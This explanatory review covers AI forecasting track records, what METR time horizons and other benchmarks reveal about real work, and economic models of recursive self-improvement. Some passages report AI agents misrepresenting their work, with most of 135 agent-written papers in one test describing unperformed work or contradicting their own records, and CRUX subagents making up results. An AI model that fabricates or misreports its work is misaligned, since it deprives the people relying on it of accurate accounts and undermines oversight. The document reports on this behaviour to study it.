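| April 2025 ("AI 2027" published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Several newspapers exaggerated the move to later dates by comparing the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. Kokotajlo's own median moved about two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026. It then moved earlier again, mainly because he came to think that METR's time horizon was doubling every four months, rather than the five and a half he had estimated in January. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered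 his estimate of the time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers from three years of work to one.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The much larger move to 2027 followed in November.

Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and these ones publish each revision, which makes their record unusually easy to check. Still, a sceptic can point out that Kokotajlo's median was four or five years away in December 2022 and almost five years away in January 2026, so in three years the date got no closer. Lifland's expected wait, by contrast, shrank from about 39 years to 9. Both forecasters' medians have at times moved by two years or more within twelve months, so the November dates are likely to move too.

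AI progress has been somewhat slower than the "AI 2027" scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July they had raised this to about 75%. The best score on a standard test of software repair was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with a predicted 85%. However, OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was slightly higher than predicted.

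In February, AI was also speeding up software research less than the scenario had predicted. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimate that the speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. The intelligence explosion depends on this speedup, which either grew very quickly in nine months or is still measured badly.

### Failed predictions on both sides

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades eleven prominent predictions. Of the five settled by September 2026, it counts four as misses, including Hinton's 2016 remark that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. The site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate is not a fair measure of everyone who expected fast progress.

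Underestimates of AI progress are at least as easy to find as overestimates. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", about the method behind nearly all current AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) describes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, was about 2054.

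| Prediction | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: stop training radiologists | Radiologists were not obsolete by 2021, or by 2026 | Too fast |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic: AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Missed the date | Too fast |
| Elon Musk: AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed the date | Too fast |
| Marcus, 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | Progress sped up after 2024 | Too slow |
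| AI researchers, 2024: famous open problem solved around 2054 | Solved in 2026 | Too slow, by 28 years |
| Marcus: a July 2025 forecast of rapid progress in mathematics is "pure fantasy" | AI solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026 | Too slow |

These errors differ in kind as well as direction. Hinton's remark confused reading medical images with the whole job of a radiologist. Radiologists do more than read images, so a machine can become good at reading them without removing the need for radiologists. Marcus and the surveyed researchers were wrong about what AI itself could do. Marcus's essay did make a subtler argument than its title, that neural networks would need help from symbolic methods. Today's systems do write code and use proof checkers, but the networks themselves also kept improving.

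Todd found that company leaders were usually only a little too optimistic, and that things they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. Although such delays are a serious failing in a sales pitch, they are a small error in a forecast about the next decade.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed Hinton's warnings altogether in September 2026, saying that all of his predictions had been wrong (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). Hinton answered that rogue AI agents that learn to communicate with each other had recently been dismissed as science fiction, "and it's all happened". He also said that his warning about extinction was a statement of risk, not a specific prediction. Hinton's mistake about radiology is a good reason to doubt his judgement of how quickly a profession will change, but it has much less bearing on whether an AI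 system could escape its operators.

### Capabilities and social effects

These examples suggest that people who expect fast progress are right about capabilities and wrong about society. Nardo (2026) defends roughly that view in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, saying that Kokotajlo's technical forecasts mostly held up while his political and cultural ones mostly failed. "AI 2027" also fits the pattern. In its scenario, China centralises its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026, but several Chinese companies still compete independently in reality.

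On capabilities, the claim holds against the superforecasters of 2022 and the researchers of 2024, but not when comparing people who all follow AI closely. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom expected human-level AI fairly soon. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too high for software repair (88%, against a result of 81%) and too low for computer security (62%, against a result of 82%).

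People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better on these questions than those who expected it later. Two forecasters can both accurately predict the coming year's test scores and still disagree about how far AI with those scores is from superintelligence. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Erdil as an example.

Forecasts of AI's social effects have been wrong in both directions. The 421 forecasters overestimated public worry, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advance as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did. But they underestimated revenue, expecting three leading AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, when the figure reached $30.4 billion. Even the aggressive "AI 2027" underestimated revenue. Todd notes that it gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was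 earning around $65 billion. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario also underestimated chatbot use, with hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots in 2026, when the real number is above a billion.

Forecasters of fast progress have tended to exaggerate AI's effects on politics and opinion and to underestimate how quickly people would use it and pay for it. Neither error concerns the question that matters most to Narayanan and Kapoor, which is whether AI transforms the wider economy. The absence of an economic boom is consistent with the normal technology view, but it doesn't yet favour either side, because the best-known forecasters of fast progress didn't expect a boom by now either. Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that AI would not have accelerated world economic growth by 2026. Todd, who thought AGI by 2030 a real possibility, wrote in early 2025 that most of the economy would "continue pretty much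 as normal for a while".

### From near questions to one without precedent

The 2022 tournament made it possible to test whether accuracy on questions that resolve within a few years identifies the people to trust about superintelligence, because participants had also estimated the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the settled questions and any particular view of those risks, so accuracy alone could not show whose view was right.

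When Collier asked how much Kokotajlo's forecasting record should count, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." The scenario in "AI 2027" covers fewer years than his 2021 scenario but more technological change, including large organisations of agents, models that keep learning while they work, and an intelligence explosion. The 2021 scenario extended methods that already existed. The later steps in "AI 2027" depend on how research proceeds once machines run most of it, and no forecast about that has yet been confirmed or refuted.

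The choices of governments and rival companies make forecasting harder still, since they rarely follow a smooth curve. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. It is not yet clear how much of that accuracy carries over to unusual ones.

Kokotajlo's record is good evidence that capabilities will keep improving quickly over the next year or two, and weaker evidence about what happens after AI automates research. The sceptics' record has the same limit. Superforecasters earned their reputation largely on geopolitical events, and their accuracy did not carry over to AI benchmarks, so their low estimates for more distant milestones deserve no extra weight. The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*,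 will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and the domain experts 9%.

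## What test results show about real work

Whether high test scores mean that an AI system could do a researcher's job depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. A written driving exam, for example, is a good test of whether someone knows traffic law but a poor test of whether they can drive.

Critics of short forecasts think AI benchmarks often overstate practical ability. Kapoor writes in *Developing rigorous AI evaluation for trustworthy science and policy* that benchmarks reward shortcuts over genuine capabilities. A score can be too high because test designers favour tasks a computer can mark, companies train their models on similar tasks, or the marking ignores something a customer would insist on. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a standard test of software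 repair. Maintainers, the people responsible for a shared body of code, rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the test, because of poor code quality or broken conventions.

Scores can also be too low, usually because the testers gave the model poor tools or too small a budget. Weak construct validity makes a test's scores unreliable, but a sceptic still has to show that they are too high.

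### How METR computes a time horizon

Most benchmarks report the share of questions that a model answers correctly, and it is hard to know what a score of 60% would mean for an employer. METR's time horizon measures ability in hours of human work instead. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure and timed skilled people on software and research tasks that took from seconds to hours. The blog emptysqua.re gives the example of speeding up a Python program by moving work to a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

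Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates the human time for a task to the model's chance of completing it. A simple version of the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success, which is the case where t equals h. It describes how difficult the task is, not how long the model works, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in much less than ten hours.

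Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and Ziegler and colleagues found that the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve.

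The twelve-hour figure is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 could do nearly all the tasks in the test and few were long enough to show its limits. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a gap equal to over a year of progress at one doubling every four months.

METR's fourth-quarter update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and presents results for public models. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. It gives the doubling time on the original chart as four months.

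A small difference in doubling time has large consequences. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after m months it is the starting horizon multiplied by 2^(m ÷ d). For a hypothetical model that starts at ten hours:

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | Two-year figure in 40-hour weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 80 hours | 640 hours | 16 |
| Seven months | About 33 hours | About 108 hours | 2.7 |

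Both doubling times come from real data, yet after two years one projection is six times the other. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, an error of that size in the starting point shifts a forecast by only about five months, so the starting point matters less than the doubling time. The doubling time itself could change if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

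Each doubling of the time a task takes people may not add the same difficulty for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains, so some of the past growth was easier than it looked on the chart. Above 30 minutes, however, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so this result gives no particular reason to expect a slowdown on longer tasks.

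### What the curve leaves out

Real work is usually messier than a test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR had rated its own tasks for features that make real-world work hard, and that no model then tested succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Much stronger models have appeared since, so that result matters less now than whether performance on messy tasks improves as fast as performance on tidy ones. If it does, messiness only delays the forecast by a fixed period. If it improves more slowly, the headline time horizon becomes less and less informative about real work.

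A model's measured horizon also depends on which tasks are tested. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that then separated the best models. Most were cybersecurity or machine-learning engineering tasks, which OpenAI has openly trained its models to do. One or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably, even if its developer did not intend to cheat. The longer tasks in the new update reduce this problem, but they cannot show how models perform in occupations that METR does not test. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that the chart covers only programming and AI research, and does not measure how many jobs AI can displace or how likely an AI takeover is. People have cited the chart as evidence about both.

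Most employees would also be dismissed if they failed half their tasks. METR publishes a second horizon at 80%, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes as more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review. The formula above shows how much the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. If b is 1, a model with a ten-hour horizon at 50% has a horizon of two and a half hours at 80%, and only about six minutes at 99%. Real values of b differ, and nobody should trust the curve that far from the middle, where a few badly designed tasks could determine the result.

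How much this matters depends on how hard the agent's work is to check. A programmer with good automatic tests can run an agent and keep only the work that passes. Someone who asks an agent for legal advice may not be able to tell which half of it is good.

The curve also doesn't measure coordination with people. A test task comes with instructions and a way of scoring the result, whereas an employee often has to find out what a client wants, persuade a colleague to help, or notice that the assignment no longer makes sense. A 640-hour horizon would mean that the model succeeded half the time at self-contained tasks, like METR's, that take a skilled person that long. It would not mean that a company could replace an employee for 16 weeks.

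### Verifiable and open-ended work

Kapoor and Narayanan's main argument about capability is now the gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks. They no longer rely much on the general complaint that benchmarks are unrealistic.

The way models are trained may explain why they do better on tests than in real work. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a computer can check each attempt in seconds, but much less well for choosing a research direction, where success may take years to appear and experts may disagree about whether it has.

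METR's update includes some tasks of this kind. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". (The bar must be lower than real usefulness to METR's staff, or the two findings would conflict.)

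This supports the claim that there is a gap, but not yet the claim by Kapoor and colleagues that it is growing. Showing growth would require measuring performance on both kinds of task repeatedly, on comparable scales. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The one comparison over time in METR's results shows models getting better at an open-ended task.

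*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own agents, which completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models. Code is usually easier to check than a research idea, so verifiability cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI also found that its models did worse on tasks set by its employees than on METR's original suite, but the employees' tasks were both harder and less verifiable, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

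The research group Epoch AI tested six models directly on real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though Fable 5.2 and Astra had the two highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capability. One research organisation is a narrow sample of employers, but the test included some of the best public models, so the critics' argument does not depend on outdated systems.

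### An attempt to automate AI research

The most detailed evidence for the gap comes from CRUX, a project whose leaders include Narayanan and Kapoor, which gives agents long, realistic assignments and studies what they do. In its first experiment, the agent largely succeeded. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes how the agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, needing human help once, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials.

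In the second experiment, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent tried to answer each question without seeing the paper, and the original authors graded its work as if reviewing for the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. It avoids the inconsistency of ordinary peer review, where two NeurIPS committees judging the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The agent also could not look up the answers, because nobody had published them.

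One question was how to control the personas of language models. The other was how to detect when the data in a table have changed so much that a model trained on the earlier data may no longer be reliable. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools and delegate work to copies of itself. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power for experiments, and access to the web and to AI reviewers. People stepped in to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day (included in the six), and ask for a more readable draft.

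The reviewers rejected both papers. On the conference's six-point scale, the persona paper got 2 and the data paper got 1. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute called the persona paper's methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the second agent had tried a few signals, found they failed, and concluded that no signal could work.

The agents did the engineering well. They repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. Both reviewers were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and found the agents' initial hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to cheat, and the agents gave up attractive claims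 when the data did not support them.

The agents lacked judgement about what to do next. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The data agent tried six approaches, rejected them all within fourteen hours on weak evidence, and never changed direction again. The agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of review, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's own Codex program, failed in similar ways on the same data question, though it found a better dataset and spent its whole budget in just over two days.

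These results are strong evidence about the two projects, but only weakly support conclusions about AI research in general. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the study's design and interpretation. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research. Some outside experts thought tighter controls on the agent would have prevented some of the failures, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Nature* report.

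Other groups have found similar weaknesses. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a test in which scientists at American national laboratories supplied unpublished research directions and the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. Unlike the CRUX agents, these agents were often dishonest, and 114 papers failed the test's integrity check, mostly because they described work the agents had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agents' own records.

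Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) found that the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gains. The agents could measure how well they were doing but still did not find the researchers' idea. Open-ended tasks can therefore be difficult in at least two ways. In CRUX the agents had trouble judging whether their work was any good, and in Epoch's test they had trouble finding a good approach.

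Rabanser and colleagues' examination of the operating system from Google's agent demonstration belongs with these studies. A prompt of many thousands of lines can answer many of the questions that make a project open-ended, such as what to build and what counts as finished. Outsiders who have not seen the prompt cannot tell how much Google's engineers had already decided. The demonstration supports the claim that agents can carry out long, well-specified projects, but it adds little evidence about whether they can choose and define one.

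The CRUX results also suggest a way to close the gap. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, though they gave serious and trivial ones similar weight. If such reviewers could reliably recognise good research, companies could use their verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning, and part of an open-ended task would become verifiable. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether this would work, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

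AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes its findings as tentative and says the tests will be repeated with newer models and better tools. Recent history suggests the repeat tests will matter a great deal.

### Tests that models failed and then passed

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of reasoning problems in interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* in March, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

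The March result proved within eight months not to be a lasting limit of language models. Astra also scored almost 30 percentage points higher with different tools, which shows that a test can understate a model's ability. A similar gain is possible in CRUX, although its repeat with Codex did not produce one.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) is closer to ordinary work because it tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about twice the score of either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

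| Test | Earlier result | Result in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (March 2026) | 79% on the standard setup, 100% on an adapted one |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% |
| METR's evaluation-design tasks | "Clearly below the bar" (a year earlier) | "Borderline above the bar" |
| Epoch AI's own staff tasks | No earlier result | No model met the employee standard |

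The freelance result is harder for the critics to explain than the ARC-AGI-3 result, because it depends on a judgement of professional quality. It is strong evidence that progress extends beyond tasks that can be marked automatically. But a freelance project comes with a brief from a client who has already decided what is worth making. Even then, Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional in nearly 59% of cases. The model also did not meet Epoch's standard for an employee, which is believable alongside its strong freelance result because doing a job is different from completing a defined project.

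### What the mathematical proofs add

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. In December Anthropic published a counterexample found by an internal Claude model. It settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operations on infinite-dimensional spaces. These are proofs of difficult theorems, and nobody can dismiss them as memorised exam answers.

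At first sight, these results fit the critics' account well. A formal proof is about as easy to verify as intellectual work can be, and human mathematicians had already chosen the problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. That is a remarkably high rate for open problems, and the failures did little harm because mathematicians could discard them, but an employee with the same success rate would be useless at tasks nobody could check.

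In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a related argument in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but wrote that solving them is only a proxy for understanding, which is the real goal. Deciding which questions matter and building theories that explain why a result is true are still open-ended tasks.

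But a proof checker can only confirm that a finished proof is correct. To solve a famous problem, a model still has to propose approaches, recognise dead ends and try something new, which the CRUX agents did badly. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz's view that OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture introduces a completely new construction. (The conjecture concerns how closely an efficient algorithm can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems.) A general lack of creativity in AI is therefore a poor explanation for the CRUX agents' poor performance.

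A better explanation may be that models can now be highly inventive when the goal is exact, but go wrong when they must also decide what would count as success. If so, the proofs remove invention from the list of things AI cannot do, but judgement about goals and evidence remains on it. The comparison between the proofs and CRUX is imperfect, though, because the mathematics came partly from unreleased models stronger than the one used in CRUX. A fair test would give the same model both kinds of work.

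### Consistency on easy questions

A model that can prove a famous theorem may still get a simple question wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. They wrote these by starting from questions that some model had already answered incorrectly. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when a question counted only if the model answered it and its close variants correctly on every try.

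Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and letting a model reason for longer helped much less there than with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. For unsupervised work, the worst performance is often more important. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time and never corrects a mistake will complete fifty steps without error only about 22% of the time.

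The exam has a disproportionate number of questions that models find difficult, so they fail more often on it than in ordinary use. Agents can also catch mistakes before they spread. In the CRUX experiments, subagents made up or misreported results five times, and the supervising agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case. It was much worse at judging whether the project was worth continuing.

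## Whether AI research can speed itself up

An AI agent that runs research projects badly may still help skilled researchers work faster. Better agents would then arrive sooner and speed up research further. The forecasts of superintelligence in 2027 or 2028 depend heavily on this feedback.

### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic version of the argument in a 1965 paper. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design still better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the passage in full.

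The argument needs four premises:

1. AI can do AI research.
2. More research produces better AI.
3. The gains do not shrink too fast as researchers use up the easier discoveries.
4. Nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power, limits the pace.

The first premise is true by Good's definition, because a machine that outperforms everyone at everything also outperforms them at AI research. The premise is partly true of real systems. Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software, but writing code is only part of research.

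The second premise has good historical support. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 in seven years.

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he skipped the last two premises. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some other input runs short. A company could therefore automate all its research and still see progress slow.

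### A model of the feedback

Economists had studied a similar question about ordinary technology long before. Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, which in common notation is:

dA/dt = c · R^λ · A^φ

A is the level of AI technology. It could be the efficiency of algorithms, meaning how little computing power a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. R is research effort, which includes human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power they use for experiments. The constant c sets the scale.

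The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of discovery. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort raises the rate by only about 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work.

The exponent φ (phi) is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier and negative if they make new ones harder. If research effort stays fixed, technology grows at a steady percentage rate only when φ is exactly 1. In industries from farming to semiconductors, φ has been well below 1, so those industries have needed more and more research to keep growing at the same rate.

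AI could change this by supplying the effort itself. If R grows in proportion to A, then A can replace R in the formula, with the constant adjusted to match:

dA/dt = c · A^(λ + φ)

Everything now depends on whether λ + φ is more or less than 1. Suppose that the first doubling of A takes a year:

| λ + φ | Each later doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Takes 15% longer than the one before | 20 years |
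| 1.0 | Takes the same time | 10 years |
| 1.2 | Takes 13% less time than the one before | 5.8 years |

With a sum of 1.2, doubling times shorten so quickly that A becomes infinite after about 7.7 years. No real technology can do that, so the exponents must eventually fall, and the practical question is how far progress gets before they do. Progress continues even with a sum below 1. In the first row, technology improves a thousandfold in 20 years without any growth in human effort.

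*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds the condition that models must also become more efficient to run. If a new model is smarter but needs just as much compute, the company's chips can run only as many AI researchers as before, and a fixed number of researchers cannot keep growth exponential. Efficiency gains increase the number of AI researchers, much as population growth increases the number of inventors in an economy that depends on human ones.

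### How strong the feedback is now

When φ is below 1, the condition λ + φ > 1 is the same as λ ÷ (1 − φ) > 1. Cunningham and colleagues call this ratio the return to research. While progress is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers can estimate it without knowing λ or φ separately.

They put it at about 1, exactly on the dividing line. One study found that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, and the number of researchers and the supply of chips have each grown roughly threefold a year too. But estimates of algorithmic progress vary a great deal. If research effort triples each year, the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list imply the following returns:

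| Estimated yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied return to research |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (initial training of small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times (initial training of the largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3 times (initial training) | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times (the whole training process) | 1.1 |
| 10 times (the whole training process) | 2.1 |

The lowest figure implies that progress slows to a halt, and the highest implies that it accelerates explosively. These data don't justify confidence in either outcome.

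The simple model also assumes that research effort grows in proportion to technology, which may not be true while people still do much of the work. Cunningham and colleagues tested this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

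The observed gain was about 9% per point. Anthropic's staff had reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. The staff probably overestimated the benefit, so the true figure may be lower. But 9% is an average over a period in which each new model seems to have helped more than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that in September 2026 the feedback was not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but that it was getting stronger and they could not rule one out in the near future.

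### How slow steps limit fast ones

Even strong feedback can run into a bottleneck. Suppose AI makes 80% of research work instantaneous while the other 20% stays at human speed. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 20, so research goes five times faster, and no further improvement in the automated part will make it faster still. The general formula is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

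Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI does the 80% ten times faster instead of instantly, the whole project goes only 3.6 times faster. If AI can do 95% of the work instantly, the limit rises to 20.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used related reasoning to interpret a figure from Anthropic, whose staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding is half of a researcher's job, a standard economic formula implies that eight times the code yields only about 2.8 times the research output (the square root of eight). Assuming the new code is as good as the old, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher achieves, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

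Computing power is the most widely discussed bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing for the final training of models and the rest for experiments. Many automated AI researchers sharing those chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to answer this using ten years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They fitted two versions of their model and got conflicting answers.

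Better algorithms may also need more computing power to help much. Past advances in algorithms have helped large models far more than small ones, so the gains might run out if the supply of chips stayed fixed. However, developers may have found algorithms that favor large models because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they would have had more reason to look for algorithms that work without more chips.

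Judgement about what to try is harder to measure. The newsletter The Attack Surface points out that there is no answer key for which hypotheses will prove promising, and the agents in the CRUX study chose badly. But Cunningham and colleagues also report that in an Anthropic comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. Anthropic ran this test itself, and making good individual decisions is easier than directing a project for months.

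The Attack Surface adds that even experienced scientists can't reliably tell in advance which ideas will be revolutionary. AI could therefore match them without much foresight by trying more ideas, but testing those ideas would take even more computing power.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks the low apples in a harvest. The first results look impressive, but people still have to pick the high ones. Some improvements also have a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, however many agents work on it.

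The main counterargument is that the slow 20% could shrink. Researchers who are short of computing power can run smaller experiments, abandon hopeless ones earlier and write more efficient code, and AI can help with each. If such methods cut the slow part of the project from 20 days to ten, the limit on the speedup rises from five times to ten. Companies also earn more money from better models, which they can spend on more chips. Whitfill and Cunningham wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any one bottleneck was not overwhelming and that they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

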